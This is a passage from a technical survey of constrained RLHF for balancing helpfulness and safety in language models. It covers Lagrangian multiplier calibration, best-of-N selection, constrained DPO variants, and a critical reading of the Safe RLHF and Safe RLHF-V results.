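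Another version, trained for comparison, added consistency and box overlap to the reward with fixed weights before standardising. Contradictory reasoning fell to 4.2%, but accuracy slipped to 65.0%. This version also used a different reward formula and left out the judge of visual claims, so the order of operations may not be the cause.

### Program checks and human preferences

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human comparisons. Programs computed the scores for the gridworld, driving, arithmetic and budget tasks, and Kancheti and colleagues used AI judges and a program that compared boxes. *AP-GRPO* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also standardises scores separately and uses an adaptive multiplier, to reconstruct what people with speech disorders meant to say. Its scores come from speech-recognition and phoneme models, not from listeners' preferences.

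The formula for the effective weight applies to any score, but its practical consequences may differ in RLHF. Combining first does the most damage when a whole group gets the same score, which often happens with yes/no checks. A learned reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so this case should be rarer.

Separate standardising, however, becomes riskier. Suppose a cost model gives four harmless gardening answers costs of −5.01, −5.01, −4.99 and −4.99. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the standardised costs are −1, −1, 1 and 1. These are as large as the standardised costs on the risky prompt, where the gap was 4 points instead of 0.02. Training would penalise the higher-cost answers just as strongly, even though the difference is probably noise. Combining first avoids this because such a small spread barely affects the combined score.

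Dropping the standard deviation also avoids the problem. A developer who still needs scores on a common scale could divide each one by its standard deviation over a large, fixed set of prompts. This only changes the units, so the multipliers can adjust for it without changing the best policy.

### When one objective improves and another declines

Careful scaling does not ensure that all the objectives improve together. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) count a run as showing *interference* if one objective improves while another falls below its own peak by more than 15% of its range and by more than the noise.

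The researchers used REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO, for their main experiments. They then repeated one experiment with GRPO, training three small models on mathematics problems for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. For each model they tried ten ways of combining the objectives, including a Lagrangian method with adjustable multipliers and their own remedy. Interference appeared in all 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models, so neither of these methods prevented it there. It appeared in only one of the ten runs on the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that interference depended more on the model than on the method.

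Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula for a small policy update of size $\eta$. The average score on objective $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big(R_m(x,y),S(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is positive when responses with a higher combined score tend to score higher on objective $m$. If more helpful responses tend to be more harmful, a high enough multiplier on harmfulness makes the covariance for helpfulness negative, and helpfulness falls. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cannot change the covariance's sign for a single prompt, but it changes each prompt's weight, so it can change the sign of the average across prompts.

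However, the formula did not predict the main failure. In the REINFORCE++ runs, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet one model's accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% under equal fixed weights. The same model finished at 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, so most of the loss came from also training on the other objectives. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the formula describes one small step, not a whole run.

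Their definition also compares each objective with its own peak rather than with a required minimum. In constrained RLHF, a fall from the peak to the threshold can be acceptable if other objectives improve in return. But an objective that is being optimised has no threshold to limit its fall. A developer who trains for both accuracy and brevity, and cannot accept a loss of accuracy, should therefore enforce a minimum on accuracy, as the GSM8K experiment did.

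## Fixing the multipliers first, or training on preference pairs

The methods described so far adjust the multipliers while the policy trains, and many of their problems arise because the multipliers and the policy keep changing in response to each other. The closed-form policy lets a developer find the right multipliers before training instead. It expresses the best policy for any choice of multipliers as a reweighting of the reference policy, so the search needs only responses from the reference policy.

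### A search over a single number

Take one enforced objective with reward $R_j$ and threshold $b$, and let $R_s$ be the weighted sum of the optimised rewards. The dual function $g(\lambda)$ is the value of the Lagrangian under the best policy for each multiplier, and its first two derivatives are

$$g'(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big]-b,\qquad g''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big(R_j(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

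The slope $g'$ is the best policy's margin over the threshold. The variance cannot be negative, so the dual function is convex and its slope never falls as $\lambda$ rises. The right multiplier is the value of $\lambda$ where the slope reaches zero, or $\lambda = 0$ if the slope is already positive there.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds this point by binary search, which tests the middle of a range and keeps the half that contains the answer. In the earlier two-response problem, with a threshold of 0.9 and a starting range of 0 to 4, the search goes as follows:

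| Multiplier tested | Share of safe responses | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100% | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 70% | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | almost 100% | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 99.7% | 1 to 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 96.6% | 1 to 1.125 |
| 1.0625 | 89.1% | 1.0625 to 1.125 |

The exact answer is about 1.067. Twenty steps would narrow the range to about four millionths.

With several enforced objectives, the dual function is still convex, but binary search no longer works because changing one multiplier also changes the average rewards for the others. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent instead, and prove that it converges quickly near the solution if no enforced reward is redundant. If two enforced rewards always rise and fall together, many pairs of multipliers give the same policy, so the solution is not unique.

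### Estimating the multiplier from samples

The search needs the average score of $\pi_\lambda$, a policy that nobody has trained. To estimate it, the developer samples $K$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and gives response $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((R_s(x,y_i)+\lambda R_j(x,y_i))/\beta\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big((R_s(x,y_k)+\lambda R_j(x,y_k))/\beta\big)}$$

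The weighted average of $R_j$ over the $K$ responses estimates the average $R_j$ of $\pi_\lambda$ on that prompt. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and two responses sampled from the reference policy have combined rewards of 2 and 1. Their weights are 73% and 27%. If only the second is safe, the estimated share of safe responses under $\pi_\lambda$ is 27%.

The language model and the reward models each run only once. Huang and colleagues point out that the developer can then reuse the same scores to find the multiplier for a different threshold or $\beta$.

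The estimate fails when the sample contains too few good responses, because reweighting cannot add responses to the sample. Suppose the reference policy answers safely 5% of the time. With 20 responses per prompt, about 36% of prompts have no safe response in the sample, so the estimated share of safe responses cannot exceed 64%, however high the multiplier is. The search would then choose too high a multiplier for a threshold of 0.6 and would wrongly find a threshold of 0.7 unattainable. With 100 responses per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts have no safe response.

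Huang and colleagues observed the same bias with Alpaca-7B. When they sampled fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too high, particularly for strict safety requirements. The number of prompts mattered less. With 128 responses per prompt, the estimate stabilised once they used around 600 prompts.

A small $\beta$ makes the estimate worse because it concentrates the weight on very few responses. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the other's weight, so the estimate for a prompt may depend on a single response out of 128.

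*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a bound on the error from using $K$ responses per prompt. If rewards lie within $\pm R_{\max}$, costs lie within $\pm C_{\max}$ and the multiplier is at most $\lambda_{\max}$, the error in the estimated average cost is at most

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}\Big(\rho+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Big),\qquad \rho=\exp\Big(\frac{2(R_{\max}+\lambda_{\max}C_{\max})}{\beta}\Big)$$

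The bound shrinks as $K$ grows but increases exponentially as $\beta$ falls. With scores between −1 and 1, multipliers up to 2, $\beta=1$ and 20 responses, the bound is about 18,000, even though the error can't exceed 2. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with enough samples, but a developer can't use it to decide how many are enough.

### Choosing from a fixed list

If the policy only has to choose from a short list of responses, a program can calculate $\pi_\lambda$ exactly and no training is necessary. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* analyses this case. Latham and Moharrami first fit a reward model to each set of comparisons, then search for the multiplier by gradient descent, starting from zero. If $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest error in any response's enforced reward, the final policy misses the threshold by at most

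$$\varepsilon_j+\frac{LM}{T+1}$$

after $T$ steps, where $M$ is the top of the search range and $L$ is an upper limit on $g''$. The first term comes from the limited preference data, and more computation does not reduce it. The second is the error from stopping the search early. In the two-response problem, with a search range of 0 to 2, $L$ is 5 and 1,000 steps bring the second term down to 0.01.

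Their second algorithm removes the remaining violation. It raises the threshold by $\varepsilon_j$ to allow for the worst possible error, runs a binary search, and returns the policy at the upper end of the final range, which meets the raised threshold. That policy also meets the real threshold whenever the error bound holds, and the developer can choose how probable that is. If no policy can beat the raised threshold, the algorithm stops without returning one. It always succeeds when some policy beats the real threshold by more than $2\varepsilon_j$.

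The trade-off is a lower score on the main objective. Errors in the optimised reward account for at most $\varepsilon_s^2/(2\beta)$ of this loss, where $\varepsilon_s$ is the largest such error. At $\beta=1$, a largest error of 0.1 reduces the score by at most 0.005. Errors in the enforced reward can reduce the score more, because the bound on their effect is proportional to the error and to the multiplier. A developer with a limited budget for labels may therefore gain more from improving the enforced reward model.

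The theory assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features and that the program can calculate averages exactly. Latham and Moharrami call the second assumption substantial for unrestricted text generation.

They tested the first algorithm on synthetic data with 100 prompts, ten responses to each and known true rewards. As the number of comparisons rose to 3,000, both the constraint violation and the loss on the main objective fell towards zero. In their simulation on PKU-SafeRLHF, the policy met its helpfulness minimum on the test data, averaging −0.629 against a minimum of −0.647. That run used an improvised step size and an average of the multipliers, so the theorem does not cover it.

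### Choosing among sampled responses

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applies the same idea to a language model without changing the model's parameters. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ once, from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates 20 responses and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and $C$ the cost, a procedure called *best-of-N*. Changing the safety limit requires estimating $\lambda$ again but not retraining the model, although every answer requires generating 20 responses.

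They tried a series of limits on average cost with Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | unattainable | – |

The policy met every attainable limit, and the multiplier rose steeply as the limit approached the lowest cost that selection could reach. But for most limits with a positive multiplier, the average cost was about 0.13 below the limit, whereas under the exact solution it would equal the limit. At a limit of −3.50, selection without a penalty already gave an average cost of −3.503, so the multiplier could have been zero.

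Some of this margin is deliberate. The researchers recalculated the multiplier on 10,000 random resamples of their data and used the 97.5th percentile, in case the users' prompts differed from the calibration prompts. Another likely reason for the margin is that best-of-N differs slightly from the policy in the theory, although Chittepu and colleagues treat it as an exact case. The theoretical policy, $\pi_\lambda$, picks responses at random with probabilities that depend on $\beta$. Best-of-N always takes the top response, so its strength depends on the number of responses rather than on $\beta$. Picking one of the 20 responses at random, using the weights from the calibration step, would follow the theory more closely.

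Because the cost models were trained only on comparisons, the limits have no absolute meaning. The researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a similar Qwen model because the two models started at different levels.

The researchers compared methods by scoring responses to 1,024 test prompts with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the model frozen, but Safe RLHF, which trains the model with PPO, did better.

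GPT-4o-mini also rated the responses, and its ratings of best-of-N responses hardly changed with the multiplier. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one. That is plausible, but the multiplier may instead change the responses in ways that affect the cost models' scores but not other judges' ratings. Human ratings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

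### Why the guarantee covers only whole responses

Some methods steer a frozen model one token at a time, which avoids writing 20 full responses. LARA's multiplier can be used in them too, but the guarantee no longer applies. Under the ideal policy, the probability of the next token is

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\,\Big|\,x,y_{\le t}\Big]$$

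The average is over every way the reference policy might finish the response, and there are far too many to calculate. Token-level methods replace this average with a score for the unfinished text.

Even a perfect prediction of the expected combined reward would not give the right token probabilities. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that, after a certain token, the response is equally likely to end with a combined reward of 0 or 2. The exact formula multiplies the token's weight by the average of $e^0$ and $e^2$, which is about 4.2. Using the expected reward of 1 instead multiplies the weight by $e^1$, or about 2.7. Tokens that leave the outcome uncertain therefore get too little weight.

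The tested methods also varied in how well they scored unfinished text. ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete responses, and PARGS assumes each opening deserves the same label as the full response. With Llama, both scored lower on helpfulness than the model they were steering. CD-Q, which learns to predict the final score, did best of the three.

### Direct preference optimisation

Once the multiplier is known, the developer can also train a model for it in a single run. Most work in this line uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived by reading the closed-form policy backwards. If $\pi$ is the best policy for a reward $R$, then

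$$R(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels $Z(x)$, because it is the same for both responses. The loss on a comparison is then

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l|x)}\Big)$$

Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The loss starts at 0.69, when the trained and reference policies are identical. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss to 0.63. DPO needs no new responses during training, so it takes less compute than PPO and is usually more stable.

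Preference pairs are difficult to use in constrained RLHF because the available labels record which response is more helpful and which is safer, but not which has the higher combined reward $R_s+\lambda R_j$.

Huang and colleagues solve this by generating the missing labels. After finding the multiplier, they calculate the combined reward of both responses in each pair, sample a winner using the Bradley–Terry probability, and run DPO on the result. They call the method MoCAN. A second version, PeCAN, needs no reward models. It trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons, then uses their log-probabilities as rewards. This works because the constraint is a margin over the reference policy, so the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels.

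To test MoCAN, the researchers estimated multipliers for eight safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4, using 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, and trained Alpaca-7B once for each margin. Safety improved by about as much as predicted, and the models nearly met their constraints. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN was the safest of the tested methods at any given level of helpfulness. PeCAN did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate log-probabilities.

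### Other constrained forms of DPO

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2024) had already generated labels from a combined reward in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (C-DPO). They trained a policy with DPO, measured its violation, changed the multiplier, relabelled the pairs and trained again, rather than calculating the multiplier in advance. Huang and colleagues object that this repeated training takes a lot of computation and that the update lets the multiplier fall below zero, which can produce the wrong solution.

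A different approach avoids relabelling by training in two stages. It is the basis of SACPO, the method in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), by Wachi, Tran and colleagues. The closed-form policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac{R_s(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)}_{\text{best policy for helpfulness}}\;\exp\Big(\frac{R_j(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big)$$

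The developer can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, then run it again on the safety comparisons, with the helpful model as the reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The multiplier stays fixed throughout. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant criticise SACPO for having no procedure for finding the right multiplier, and for guarantees that weaken without limit as the chosen value gets further from the right one.

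Their own method, PD-DPO, also begins by training a helpful model $\pi_r$. Its loss on the safety comparisons is

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\frac1\lambda\Big[\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l|x)}+\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l|x)}\Big]\Big)$$

where $y^w$ is the *more harmful* response. The reference policy cancels from this expression. What remains is the ordinary DPO loss for preferring the safer response, with $\pi_r$ as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the coefficient. For a fixed multiplier, PD-DPO and the second stage of SACPO therefore minimise the same loss.

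PD-DPO differs mainly in having a rule for changing the multiplier. After each round of training, people judge whether sampled responses from the new model are safe, and the algorithm raises or lowers the multiplier accordingly. Du and colleagues prove that, given strict feasibility, the constraint violation and the loss on the main objective shrink with more rounds, judgements and comparisons. Their theorem covers a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not the final policy, and its error terms grow with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is enormous for a language model.

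Most of the experiments used a fixed multiplier. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B with multipliers from 1 to 4 and scored the results with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, multipliers of 2 to 4 gave better results than SACPO and about the same as P-SACPO, a variant that merges models. Since the losses are the same, the advantage over SACPO must come from the choice of multiplier or from training details such as the learning rate. The final Safe RLHF model still did better, although training it took eight GPUs instead of one.

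An adaptive version used a cost model in place of human judges. Du and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed P-SACPO, but their detailed results are hard to reconcile with this. These are average scores on the same test set, from the same scoring models, with higher scores better on both:

| Version of PD-DPO | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
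| Adaptive, cost limit 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.495 (the chosen setting) | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

At its chosen limit, the adaptive version is far worse on both objectives than the version with a fixed multiplier. Loosening the limit by only 0.005 raised helpfulness by 5.7 points, which suggests the 20-step runs were unstable. The average cost at the chosen limit was about 3, twice what the limit allows, although training used a different cost model.

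*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) is the simplest of these methods. It swaps the labels in any pair where the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs DPO once. It has no multiplier or threshold, so a developer cannot set a particular level of safety. In the tests by Du and colleagues, it did considerably worse than PD-DPO, but they left out an extra round of supervised fine-tuning that the original method includes. In the LARA experiments, best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier got higher helpfulness scores than SafeDPO from the scoring models, and similar harmlessness scores.

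MOPO (Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) keeps explicit minimums on the secondary objectives. It works with the probability that people prefer one response to another, without assuming that each response has a reward.

The methods for which Du and colleagues compare requirements and guarantees differ as follows:

| Method | Models trained | Multiplier | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
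| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Changes between training runs | None |
| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model, policy | Calculated before training | Yes, if the best policy also meets the threshold under the estimated rewards |
| SACPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Fixed by the developer | Yes, but depends on how close the multiplier is to the right one |
| PD-DPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Changes in the theory, mostly fixed in the experiments | Yes, for a policy drawn at random from all rounds |
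| SafeDPO | Final policy | None | None |

### When the network falls short of the ideal policy

The main objection to calculating the multiplier in advance is that the multiplier is correct only for the ideal policy $\pi_\lambda$. The trained neural network only approximates that policy, so it can miss the threshold even if the multiplier is exact.

In the two-response problem with a threshold of 0.9, the ideal policy raises the share of safe responses from 70% to 90%. If training produces only 80% of the intended change in log-odds, the model answers safely 87.3% of the time. A multiplier of about 1.084 instead of 1.067 would correct the shortfall, but the shortfall can't be detected without measuring the trained model.

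Huang and colleagues found that predicted and measured safety matched closely, which suggests that the error can be small. However, they tested one 7-billion-parameter model with one constraint, and they used the same cost model to predict safety and to measure it. Their theoretical guarantee also weakens as the trained policy moves away from the reference, because it is based on the reward models' accuracy on the reference policy's responses.

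Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the one-shot method, respond to the objection in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. They train a model fully at one multiplier, update the multiplier, and repeat. This resembles C-DPO, but they also analyse how far the network's limitations can move the result from the ideal. According to Du and colleagues, the analysis assumes that this gap is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex. Updating the multiplier this way requires several training runs, which the one-shot method was meant to avoid.

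Repeated training can correct a multiplier that is too low, but it cannot overcome every limitation of the network. Suppose that a network can learn only three policies:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

With a safety threshold of 2, B is the best choice. But maximising helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times safety never selects B. It selects A when $\lambda$ is below 4/3 and C when $\lambda$ is above 4/3. The developer ends up with C, which is safer than required and one point less helpful than B. This cannot happen if the policy can take any form, because a mixture of A and C would then meet the threshold exactly and be more helpful than B.

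Using DPO for the training step also requires enough data and a network flexible enough to represent the solution. Otherwise, it may not reach the same policy as RLHF. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, from May 2026, adds a term in favour of preferred responses, and a small example shows why this might help. Suppose that the reference policy gives the rejected response ten times as often as the preferred one, and that the preferred response leads by one point of reward. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2.7. It still gives the rejected response 3.7 times as often, even though the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

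## Comparing the result with single-reward RLHF

Constrained RLHF takes more work than ordinary RLHF because it needs separate labels, a cost model and a way to set the multipliers. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on which form of single-reward RLHF it is compared with. The single reward can be learned from overall preferences, calculated as a fixed-weight sum of several rewards, or defined by a formula that gives one objective precedence over another.

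### Equivalence with a fixed-weight sum

In theory, a sum with fixed weights can reach every policy that constrained RLHF can. Let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal multipliers and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the combined reward $S_{\lambda^*}$, which is a weighted sum of all the rewards, as Li and colleagues write it. For any other policy $\pi$ that meets the thresholds,

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\pi^*,\lambda^*)\;=\;J(\pi^*)$$

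The first inequality holds because the average shifted rewards of $\pi$ are at least zero, so adding them cannot lower its score. The second holds because $\pi^*$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. The last step follows from complementary slackness, which makes the extra terms for $\pi^*$ sum to zero. So $\pi^*$ solves the constrained problem. With a KL penalty, it is also the only policy that maximises $S_{\lambda^*}$, so ordinary RLHF on that single reward has the same solution.

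Conversely, if a developer picks any non-negative weights, finds the ideal policy for them and measures its average scores, that policy solves the constrained problem with those scores as thresholds. Constrained RLHF therefore can't reach any policy that single-reward RLHF couldn't reach with the right weights. The difference is that constrained RLHF finds the weights from the required minimum scores, while a developer who starts with the weights learns only afterwards which minimums they satisfy.

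With one enforced objective, a developer could find the weight by trial and error. A higher weight never lowers the average safety score of the ideal policy, so each training run could halve the range of possible weights. But each halving requires a full run, and the resulting weight is valid only for the reward models and reference policy used in the search.

In the earlier two-response problem, the unsafe response leads by 1 point on helpfulness, and a weight of 1 on safety gives 70% safe responses. If the developer retrains the helpfulness model and the lead grows to 1.2 points, the old weight gives only 4% safe responses. An adaptive multiplier would rise to 1.2 and bring the share back to 70%. This matters for projects that train in rounds. Dai and colleagues fitted new reward and cost models in each of their three rounds, so they would have had to recheck a fixed weight each time.

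### Where the equivalence ends

The argument needs the KL penalty. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows what can happen without one. In the example, an agent starts in a left or a right state. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained reward. On the right it earns 1 on both. Suppose that only the immediate reward counts, the agent starts on the left three times out of four, and the constrained reward must average at least zero:

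| Behaviour on the left | Main reward | Constrained reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always move | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.5 |
| Move one time in three | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best policy that meets the requirement has to randomise. At the optimal multiplier of 1, all three policies have the same combined reward, so maximising it does not identify the right one. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

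Adjusting the multiplier slowly, so that the policy can catch up each time, does not help either. In Szepesvári's simulation of a similar problem, this made the policy keep jumping between its two extremes. It settled on the right mixture only when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. With a KL penalty, the opposite can be true. In the two-response problem, a smaller multiplier step stopped the swings.

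*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a larger class of problems whose goals no fixed reward can express. These goals depend on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action, not just on the sum of separate rewards.

For a language model, the need to randomise is usually a minor problem, even without a KL penalty. With one constraint and a finite list of prompts and responses, there is an optimal policy that randomises on at most one prompt. On every other prompt, one response has the highest combined reward. The problem becomes serious when many prompts involve the same trade-off, as they do if helpfulness and safety are both yes/no scores. At a weight of 1, a helpful, unsafe response then ties with an unhelpful, safe one on every prompt that offers that choice.

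A very small KL penalty restores the equivalence only on paper, because the policy is then extremely sensitive to the weight.

Neural networks cause a different difficulty, because the theory assumes that the policy can take any form. *Position* points out that fixed weights reach only the points of the trade-off curve on its convex envelope, so they miss any policy in a dent in the curve. The earlier network that could learn only three policies had such a dent. A developer cannot easily check for one in advance, since this requires knowing the curve near the threshold, which means solving the constrained problem. An adaptive multiplier does not always solve this, because each update still improves a weighted sum and training may swing between policies on either side of the dent.

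Even when a fixed weight gives the right optimum, training may not reach it, because a run stops after a limited number of updates. A policy trained under a heavy safety penalty early in the run may therefore differ from one trained with a constant weight. Experiments are needed to tell whether this helps or hurts.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts, which made useful comparisons easy to collect.

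In each round, the current model generated three to six different responses per prompt. Crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then used PPO with a multiplier to train the next model. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. The first round's prompts came mainly from public safety datasets. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model, a practice called red-teaming, and added the kinds of prompt that had succeeded.

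Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The table shows Beaver-v3's gain over Alpaca-7B, with the win rate that such a gain implies on the usual Elo scale:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
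|---|---|---|
| Human | +363.86 (89%) | +237.98 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (80%) | +268.31 (82%) |

The model became both safer and more helpful. Most of the improvement in the last round was in helpfulness, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the multiplier. The model was already safe enough, so the multiplier put little weight on making it more harmless.

These gains are large, but they measure the effect of the whole programme, not just the constraint. Beaver-v3 had trained on three rounds of new labels and two rounds of red-teaming prompts. A tenth of the red-teaming prompts went into the evaluation set, so Beaver-v3 had trained on the same kinds of attack and Alpaca-7B had not. Dai and colleagues did not train an ordinary RLHF model on the same prompts over three rounds. Such a model would also have become safer, perhaps by a lot.

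### Overall preferences and seven fixed weights

The researchers tested two kinds of single reward on a smaller scale. For the first, crowdworkers relabelled each pair of responses from round one with a single overall preference. The researchers fitted one reward model to these labels and trained with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably over Alpaca-7B, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

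This comparison changes both the labels and the training objective at once. If all annotators traded helpfulness against harm at the same rate, a reward model fitted to their overall preferences would approximate a weighted sum, with a weight that nobody had chosen or written down, and the result would be one point on the same trade-off curve. These annotators apparently leaned towards helpfulness, and different instructions might have changed this. The lower agreement on overall labels suggests that they did not all use the same rate, in which case the fitted reward mixes several rates.

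The second baseline kept the separate reward and cost models and replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight $\nu$:

$$R_\nu(x,y)=R(x,y)-\nu\,C(x,y)$$

Dai and colleagues call this *reward shaping*. They trained with seven weights and compared each result with Alpaca-7B:

| Weight on cost | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | Too much emphasis on helpfulness, at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | Both improved, but less than with Safe RLHF |
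| 5, 10, 100 | Too much emphasis on harmlessness, at the expense of helpfulness |

The middle row conflicts with the theory. If the seven weights had only missed the best value, Safe RLHF should have fallen between two of them on the same curve, better than each on one objective and worse on the other. The researchers instead found that it performed better overall than the moderate weights.

A difference in the relative strength of the KL penalty may explain part of this. Safe RLHF divides its training signal by $1+\lambda$, which keeps the signal about the same size whatever the multiplier. The formula for $R_\nu$ doesn't include this division. If the training code followed the formula as printed, a weight of 100 multiplied differences in cost by 100 but left the KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty barely limited how far the policy drifted from the reference. The runs with high weights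 would then have tested weak regularisation as well as a strong emphasis on safety. This explains less at weights of 1 and 2, where the changing multiplier may have given a real advantage during training.

Another reason for caution is that humans compared the three Beaver models with Alpaca-7B, but only GPT-4 judged the two baselines. Human and GPT-4 ratings of Beaver-v3's helpfulness differed by almost 120 Elo points, so a modest lead in GPT-4's ratings might not appear in a human evaluation.

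When a further test used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the usual cost model. So in these runs, both the quality of the safety signal and the method of weighting it mattered.

### A test on models that read images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. They are partly the same team as Dai and colleagues. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to compare the responses with those of each untrained model on five benchmarks. The table gives the average win rates over the five, where 50% means no change:

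| Starting model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

Both scores rose in every case. The paper's abstract reports gains of 34.2% for safety and 34.3% for helpfulness. These seem to be relative to 50%, since the averages here are about 17 to 25 percentage points above 50%.

The main baselines were PPO on the helpfulness reward alone and PPO on the safety reward alone. On VLSBench, one of the five benchmarks, helpfulness-only training of Qwen2-VL-7B gave win rates of 85.9% for helpfulness and 43.7% for safety. The constrained version had a much higher safety win rate, 60.5%, and nearly the same helpfulness win rate, 85.0%.

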